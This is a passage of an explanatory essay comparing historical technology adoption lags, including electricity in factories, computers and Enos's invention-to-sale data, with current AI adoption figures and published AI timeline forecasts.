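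The video recorder fits the second explanation. Ampex developed it in only six years, but Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* reports that few people owned one until the late 1970s, when ownership soared because integrated circuits, a key component, had become much cheaper. Part of the delay also came from further development, since the home machine was very different from Ampex's studio recorder.

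The curve counts only users, so a house with one electric lamp counts the same as a house with forty. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measured how much people used each technology and found no S-shape.

### When technologies arrived in 166 countries

The best-known estimate of the average lag comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45.

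They had no list of arrival dates to work from, so they estimated the dates from the shape of later growth. In their model, a technology is a growing family of versions, such as successive tractors. When a country has few versions, each new one adds a lot, and use climbs steeply. Later versions add less, and the climb flattens. The logarithm of use therefore contains a term proportional to

ln(*t* − *T*),

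where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of arrival. This term grows by about 0.1 a year ten years after arrival and by only 0.02 a year after fifty. If use is still climbing steeply, after allowing for national income and a general trend, the technology must have arrived recently.

Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from a patent of 1788, and their method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The estimates are rough. The model fits Japan's figures badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet, and it dates the adoption of telephones in a few countries to before their invention. Comin and Hobijn considered the estimates plausible and precise for only about two thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology.

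The 47 years run from a technology's invention to its arrival, so they include the wait for a first sale and leave out most of the spread that follows. They are therefore not a diffusion lag, although people often use the figure that way. Comin and Hobijn's table implies that electricity arrived in the United States in about 1902, when electric motors supplied only around 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

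The average also covers many poor countries. For the United States alone, the 15 lags in their table average about 21 years. Personal computers took eight years, cell phones ten and the internet five.

Newer technologies arrived sooner after they were invented, with the average lag falling by 4.3 years for each later decade of invention. The data end in 2003, so the internet, which Comin and Hobijn date from 1983, could not have a lag of more than 20 years. The same truncation problem probably exaggerates the recent part of the trend. It can't explain the whole trend, because lags fell at almost the same pace among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to arrive.

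Comin and Hobijn noted that the trend toward shorter lags cannot last forever. Starting from the internet's eight years, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2002. Fink and colleagues, who extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries, found lags of seven years for third-generation (3G) mobile networks and two for 4G. They dated both from the first public service, but dated solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell and electric cars from a 1973 prototype, which gave lags of 56 and 37 years. Some of the apparent speed of digital technologies therefore comes from dating their invention at a later stage. The average lag for all 31 technologies was 41 years. Their abstract gives 15 years for technologies since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where the only two are 3G and 4G.

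When a technology arrives in a country also reveals little about how heavily people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which extends Comin and Hobijn's model, separates the two. A late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and lighter use shifts it down. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones. They estimate 135 percent for 4G and take this as evidence that poorer countries have leapfrogged, but their data for mobile networks count the people living within range of a signal, not how much anyone uses it.

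### How jobs spread

Evidence on more recent technologies comes from job advertisements. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) searched US patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and kept those that Wikipedia treats as technologies. They identified 1,286 technologies, including cloud computing and machine learning, and found 51 million advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned them.

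For each technology, they compared every urban area's share of these advertisements with its share of all advertisements. They then measured inequality across areas on a scale where zero means that every area has its proportional share. They dated each technology's emergence from a jump in patents mentioning it. Inequality fell by 18.5 percent in the first decade after emergence. At that pace it would take 54 years to reach zero, or 82 years in another version of the calculation.

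Both figures are extrapolations, because the data cover only about 30 years after emergence. Zero is also an extreme target, since even college graduates are spread unevenly enough across American cities to score 2.9 on the same scale. An important new technology scores about 5.6 in its first year. If a technology counts as widespread once its jobs are as evenly spread as college graduates, both estimates fall to between 35 and 40 years.

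The more relevant finding for AI is that inequality fell faster for jobs using a technology, at about 3.6 percent a year, than for jobs developing or producing it, at about 1.4 percent. At those rates, inequality would halve in about 19 years for jobs using the technology and 50 years for jobs developing or producing it. The true gap may be wider, because Kalyani and colleagues' method put only about two thirds of advertisements in the right group, and such mistakes make the groups look more alike.

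Job advertisements miss a lot of use, though. If an accountant starts using a chatbot at work, nobody advertises a job, and once everyone uses a tool, employers stop mentioning it. The study is better evidence about where new kinds of work appear than about how quickly existing workers pick up a tool.

### The factories that waited for electricity

Economists in the late 1980s were puzzled that productivity grew slowly while computers improved quickly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, pointed out that electricity, also a plainly superior technology, had done little for measured productivity for decades.

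Edison opened his first power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that electric motors were driving factory machinery soon afterward. By 1899, motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machines, and 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Devine (1983) calculated that steam supplied about 80 percent of factory power at the turn of the century. Electric motors' share passed 50 percent in 1919 and was close to 80 percent in 1929, about 45 years after their first use in a factory.

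These figures fit the S-curve well. When electricity's share was 5 percent, there was one unit of electric power for every 19 of other kinds, and at 50 percent the two were equal. The ratio of electric to other power therefore grew 19-fold in 20 years, or about 16 percent a year. Ten more years at that pace gives a share of 81 percent, almost exactly what electricity reached.

Productivity growth surged only after electric motors had gone from almost nothing to half of all factory power. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports that American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital used, grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

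David's explanation is that owners first used electric motors the way they had used steam engines. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners added an electric motor to each section of shafting and left the rest alone. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy, but the shafts still determined where the machines could go.

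The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have one story and lighter walls. Managers could place machines in the order they were used, so materials no longer doubled back through the building. They could also change one department without shutting down the others.

Unit drive was worth its cost only in a new building, and most factory owners already had serviceable buildings. Replacing them early would have lost the owners money, however good the new design was. Electricity from outside suppliers was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities cut their prices. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new factories.

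Other changes besides electrification also contributed to the faster productivity growth of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced one another. They point out that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a general cause, though electricity and higher wages both affected industry broadly. But they find that the industries that electrified most also tended to gain the most output per unit of capital, which is harder to explain by wages alone.

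### AI's record by depth of use

AI's record differs greatly depending on whether one counts people trying it, firms using it or firms earning more because of it. The table gives the newest figures for each measure and the older technology with the most similar record.

| What is counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | 100 million (2023) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | The World Wide Web |
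| US firms using AI at all | 18% (late 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | Electric motors in about 1910, but spreading faster |
| Large firms expanding their use of AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | Group drive |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Factory productivity before 1919 |

Less than four years after its public release in November 2022, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, equivalent to about one in seven people worldwide. About two decades after the invention of a usable bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Electric light spread more slowly mainly because houses had to be wired first, whereas ChatGPT, like the Web, ran on equipment that people already had. On this measure, the people who expect AI to spread quickly have been right, though a weekly user may ask only one question a week.

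Use by firms has grown more slowly. The US Census Bureau found 3.7 percent of firms using AI in 2023 and 22 percent in July 2026, but in between it broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any part of the business. Treating the two figures as one series overstates the growth, because it makes the ratio of users to non-users appear to have roughly doubled every year. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new question alone, so the ratio grew at about 46 percent a year.

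This is still much faster than the 16 percent a year for electric motors, but the comparison is imperfect because the Census counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, while the figures for motors measured how much of the work they did. Counting every factory with at least one motor would have made electricity seem to spread sooner. Rounding alone means the true figure for AI could be anywhere from 32 to 60 percent a year, and sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

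McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier McKinsey finding that more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profit. The difference between the two findings is not good evidence of rapid improvement, because a "tangible" effect is a stricter test than "any" effect.

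Software provides the clearest evidence of how much of AI's productivity gains reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

Amdahl's law could reconcile the first two figures. Suppose coding goes 2.8 times faster and the rest of the work on a release takes as long as before. Releases would rise by 30 percent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work, which is close to Narayanan's rough estimate of a third for the middle layer of a programmer's job. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 180 percent is the largest effect the study found, not an average, and more coding activity doesn't always mean faster coding. The flat downloads suggest a further limit,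 since users have only so much time to try new programs.

### Quick trial and slow effects

A rough formula shows how a billion people can use AI each week while its effect on the economy stays hard to see. The share of all working time that AI saves is

share of work in firms that use AI × share of their work it touches × time saved on that work.

Suppose that firms using AI do 22 percent of all work, that they use AI for 20 percent of that work, and that it saves 14 percent of the time those tasks take. Baily and colleagues cite a field study that found a productivity gain close to 14 percent among call-center staff. Under these assumptions, AI would save 0.6 percent of all working time. Spread over three years, that would be 0.2 percent a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity statistics. The share of work done by firms using AI could well be higher than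 22 percent, because large companies may use AI more than small ones.

Doubling the number of firms would double the result to 1.2 percent. If the same firms instead reorganized to use AI for half their work and saved 30 percent of the time on it, the result would be 3.3 percent with no new users. Most of the gain from electric motors likewise came from changing what the motors were used for. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion is essentially the difference between the first term and the other two.

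The flat profit figure may understate AI's effect. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so customers benefit while profits stay the same. Managers may also find it hard to tell how much of a year's profit came from AI.

It is equally possible that no surge is coming. Productivity growth was low before 1919 because factory owners had not yet redesigned their factories, but a technology that never came to matter much would also show rising use and little effect. Baily and colleagues sort inventions by their later effects. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity only while they are spreading. Others, like the dynamo (an electric generator), keep prompting new products and new ways of working. Others, like the microscope, make research more productive. The researchers conclude that generative AI has the traits of both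 the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. Their evidence mostly concerns the technology's characteristics, such as how many other innovations it has prompted, and they say it is too early to know whether its uses will be important enough to raise productivity growth across the economy.

Whether the wait would be as long as electricity's depends on how much the old arrangement costs to replace. A factory owner in 1905 had a building with decades of life left. A company's routines and old databases are also expensive to change, but changing them doesn't require a new building. The software methods that Redwine and Riddle studied didn't either, though, and they still spread slowly.

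David's comparison has had one test, on computers. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, as he had suggested it might, and stayed strong into the early 2000s, but the boom faded within about a decade. By Comin and Hobijn's estimates, personal computers arrived in the United States in about 1981 and electricity in about 1902. The surges in productivity therefore came roughly 15 years after computers arrived and 17 years after electricity did. Two cases are too few to establish a typical lag, especially since the arrival dates are estimates and other changes contributed to at least one of the surges.

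## Working out a forecast for AI from the lag record

American productivity surged about 15 years after computers arrived and 17 years after electricity did. If language models arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, the same lags would put a surge from AI between 2037 and 2039. Other parts of the lag record give dates from 2031 to 2072. The date depends on which event the forecaster is predicting, when the count starts, which past lags serve as the comparison, and how much to shorten them for software.

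### Choosing the event

A forecast date can change by half a century depending on which event is being forecast. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098.

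An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, though it thought that definitions and wording contributed. People asked about an occupation may picture a working hospital or court, and include in their forecasts some of the time its staff would need to change.

Enos's lags are relevant to when a new product is first sold, and diffusion lags to when it is widely used, but there is hardly any record of lags for transformative AI. Enos's list includes Newcomen's steam engine, which was conceived in 1705 and first used in 1711. But historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, so a six-year lag would not have helped predict it.

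### When the count starts

For language models, the natural starting point is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022, so the lag was three or five years, depending on which release is counted. Nine of Enos's 35 products took five years or less, so language models were in roughly the fastest quarter but still within the usual range.

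Language models have already passed from invention to first commercial use. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Adding Enos's mean lag of 13.6 years to the present would therefore wrongly place the first language-model product in the future.

Starting from 2012, when deep learning revived, doesn't change this. Google's phones were using deep networks to recognize speech by the end of that year.

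The invention-to-innovation lag still matters if the event being forecast requires an invention that nobody has made yet. Improvements to a known idea don't start a new lag. Brooks observes that once a technology works reliably in the laboratory, major tweaks to essentially the same idea arrive every six months or so. A language model that is cheaper or can read longer documents is a tweak of this kind.

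Some of what AI lacks may need more than small improvements. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work, in 2028 or 2029. But *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) also reports that in April he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems.

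Suppose one of these needs a new idea, somebody has it this year, and it behaves like the products on Enos's list. Five of the 35 went on sale within three years, so the chance of a sale by the end of 2029 is about 14 percent. If software lags are half as long, the chance rises to 40 percent, because 14 of the 35 took six years or less. Hassabis could still be right, since laboratories may already have the ideas, and he may mean a system that works in the laboratory rather than one on sale.

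### What a nine-year wait implies

Other kinds of AI are not yet on sale, such as a program that does an entire job without supervision. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the transformer was the last idea such a program needed, so that its lag began in 2017. By 2026 it has waited nine years. The quick products on Enos's list are no longer a fair comparison, because all of them were on sale by this point. A forecaster should throw them out and use the rest:

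chance of a sale in the next *u* years = (number of lags longer than *a* but not longer than *a* + *u*) / (number of lags longer than *a*),

where *a* is the number of years already waited. Fourteen of the 35 lags exceeded nine years. Eight of those ended by year 14, and the other six took 22 to 79 years. The chance of a sale by 2031 is therefore 8/14, or 57 percent. If 2031 passes without one, the list offers nothing before 2039.

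The 14 remaining lags average 25.7 years, so the average wait still to come is 16.7 years, longer than the 13.6 years expected at the start. The average rises because products with short lags drop out as time passes, leaving slower ones such as the gyro-compass and the fluorescent lamp.

Fourteen old cases can support only a rough forecast. Even if they were a random sample of overdue products, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 57 percent estimate would run from about 29 to 82 percent. They are not a random sample, and they leave out inventions that never sold, so the true chance is probably below 57 percent.

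The result is also sensitive to single dates. Changing the lag for xerography from 13 years to 25, and for crease-resistant fabrics from 14 years to three, leaves the median of the full list at eight years. Among the overdue products, the same two changes move the median from 14 years to 22, and the forecast from 2031 to 2039.

Enos had no case of a product going on sale after 15 to 21 years of waiting, but there is no reason to believe that this never happens. One way to fill the gap is to use the log-normal curve that fits his lags instead of the cases themselves. The table compares the two methods for three starting dates. Each row gives the year by which the product has an even chance of being on sale.

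| Count starts in | Years waited by 2026 | Products with longer lags | Even chance by (counting cases) | Even chance by (log-normal curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 6 | 2052 | 2034 |
| 2017 | 9 | 14 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 2026 | 0 | 35 | 2034 | 2035 |

If we forecast by counting cases, moving AI's start date five years earlier makes the forecast 21 years later, which is absurd. The curve gives about the same date for every start, because a product that has already waited has used up some of its lag but is also more likely to be a slow one, and these two effects nearly cancel. The curve's forecast is seven to nine years from now, and it would have given a similar wait in most earlier years.

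Neither method works with a very early start date. Counting from 1943, as Brooks does for neural networks, gives a wait of 83 years, which is longer than Enos's longest lag of 79 years.

### Shortening the lag for software

In the earlier example of the stage formula, software cut two thirds of the lag to a quarter of its length, which halved the total. Halving Enos's median lag of eight years gives four. Language models took three to five years, which fits that estimate, though one case can't confirm it. On this basis, an AI method invented in 2030 would have an even chance of being on sale by 2034, or by 2038 without the halving.

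The adjustment is more complicated for a product that is already overdue. Free copying and the lack of permits have applied to AI all along. If they halve the lag, a program still unsold after nine years is like an ordinary product still unsold after 18, so it is probably one of the slow ones. On the log-normal curve, halving every lag therefore cuts the remaining wait by less than half, from 7.3 years to 4.5.

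Faster research is a recent change, so it can shorten only the years still to come. Suppose that half of the remaining 7.3 years is research and that AI doubles its speed. The wait becomes

7.3 × (0.5 + 0.5/2) ≈ 5.5 years,

which moves the date from 2033 to about 2032. If the whole wait were research, the date would be 2030. These are small differences compared with the uncertainty about whether the transformer was the last idea needed.

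### From first sale to wide use

For AI that is already on sale, the table applies some of the earlier diffusion lags to a first sale in 2022.

| Past case | Years to wide use | Equivalent date for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the six computing technologies, from the mouse to the Web | 11 | 2033 |
| Median of nine consumer and energy-use products, to a fifth of peak use | 15 | 2037 |
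| Software in general, in Brooks's judgment | 20 or more | 2042 or later |
| Electric motors, to half of factory power | about 35 | 2057 |
| Technologies that reshaped the world economy, in Brooks's judgment | more than 50 | after 2072 |

Most of the 39-year spread comes from differences in the event being forecast, not from disagreement about history. Reaching a fifth of peak use is a much lower threshold than supplying half of all factory power, and reshaping the world economy is a higher one still.

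Where AI's own adoption figures exist, they are better evidence than any of these precedents. In July 2026, 22 percent of American firms were using AI, and the ratio of firms using it to firms not using it had been growing by about 46 percent a year. If that growth continued, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029 and 80 percent by mid-2033. Rounding in the survey alone means the 50 percent date could fall anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031. Firms can also count as using AI even if they use it very little.

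For transformative AI, a forecaster has to add up intervals:

date = year of the last necessary invention + lag to first sale + years to spread.

If the last invention comes in 2030, the product takes four years to reach the market, and it then spreads over 20 years, as the personal computer did, the forecast is 2054. If it spreads in ten years, the forecast is 2044. Using Enos's unshortened median of eight years to reach the market and the electric motor's 35 years to spread gives 2073. These dates are too late if a product spreads while its developers are still improving it, and too early if later users need further inventions. The lag record contains no information about when the last invention will come, so 2030 is purely an assumption, and changing it would move every forecast by the same number of years.

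### What current forecasters rely on

Several recent forecasts cover events like these. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's dates as of November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about when someone will devise, test and announce such a system, and Longterm Wiki has a copy of the page from March 2026. *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) contains Scott Alexander's estimates from June.

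| Forecast | Event | Date | Use of past lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | probably 2027 | None |
| Anthony's question, March 2026 | Someone announces a general AI system | September 2032 | Left to each forecaster |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI does half of those jobs | roughly 2044 | The personal computer's 20 years, halved |
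| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Left to each respondent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each panelist |

The dates from Metaculus and Alexander are close to the 2031 to 2035 range calculated from Enos's list for a program that does an entire job. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Alexander got his date mainly from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the calculation from Enos's list required assuming that the transformer was the last idea needed.

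The AI Futures Project also works from trends. One of its methods starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project assumed that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, and asked when it would reach the level of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the target at 20. The wait is then

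5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift, and starting there gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. No past technology enters the calculation.

Trend forecasts can change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, even his version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by that much, and they moved their dates earlier. The change shows that they take new evidence seriously, but also that the model was badly wrong about something they have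 not yet pinned down.

People disagree about whether such forecasts predict change too soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from test scores greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes reliably are much shorter than the trend lines imply, and finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

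Both could be right if test scores rose faster than people predicted but real work improved more slowly than test scores. This would fit the lag record, in which a laboratory model usually appears well before a successful field trial.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they would count such an AI even if it existed only inside a company. Someone could accept their forecast and still expect offices to take 20 years to change.

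The Forecasting Research Institute's event is closer to a first sale. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecast date already includes any wait for a product at that price, so adding Enos's lag would count the wait twice.

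The median expert's date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. If we treat these medians as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. For the overall chance to reach 50 percent, the conditional chance must reach 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so interpolating gives about 2057. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

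Only Alexander's forecast explicitly uses a historical lag. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. By his account, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most. Because AI has so far spread faster than they did, he halves that figure to get a median gap of ten years, with a 25 percent chance of less than three.

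Halving is a judgment, but Kahneman and Tversky's correction can give nearly the same result. Someone who privately guesses three years, and whose guesses are as reliable as the editor's were, should say

20 + 0.6 × (3 − 20) = 9.8 years.

Nobody has measured how reliable such guesses are for AI. The 2044 date in the table is even rougher because it adds the two median waits. When both waits can run very long, the median of their total is usually longer than the sum of their medians.

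Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, though he notes that even Waymo's regulatory delay was only about five years. His main reason for expecting a shorter one is that AI, unlike a personal computer, might install itself. He puts the median wait between AI that can do most knowledge work and AI that is clearly better than the top human experts at four years, and the median diffusion gap at ten. He therefore expects that, in most cases, much more capable AI will arrive before businesses have finished adopting the earlier kind. The personal computer's 20-year lag would then be a guide only to the early part of AI's spread.
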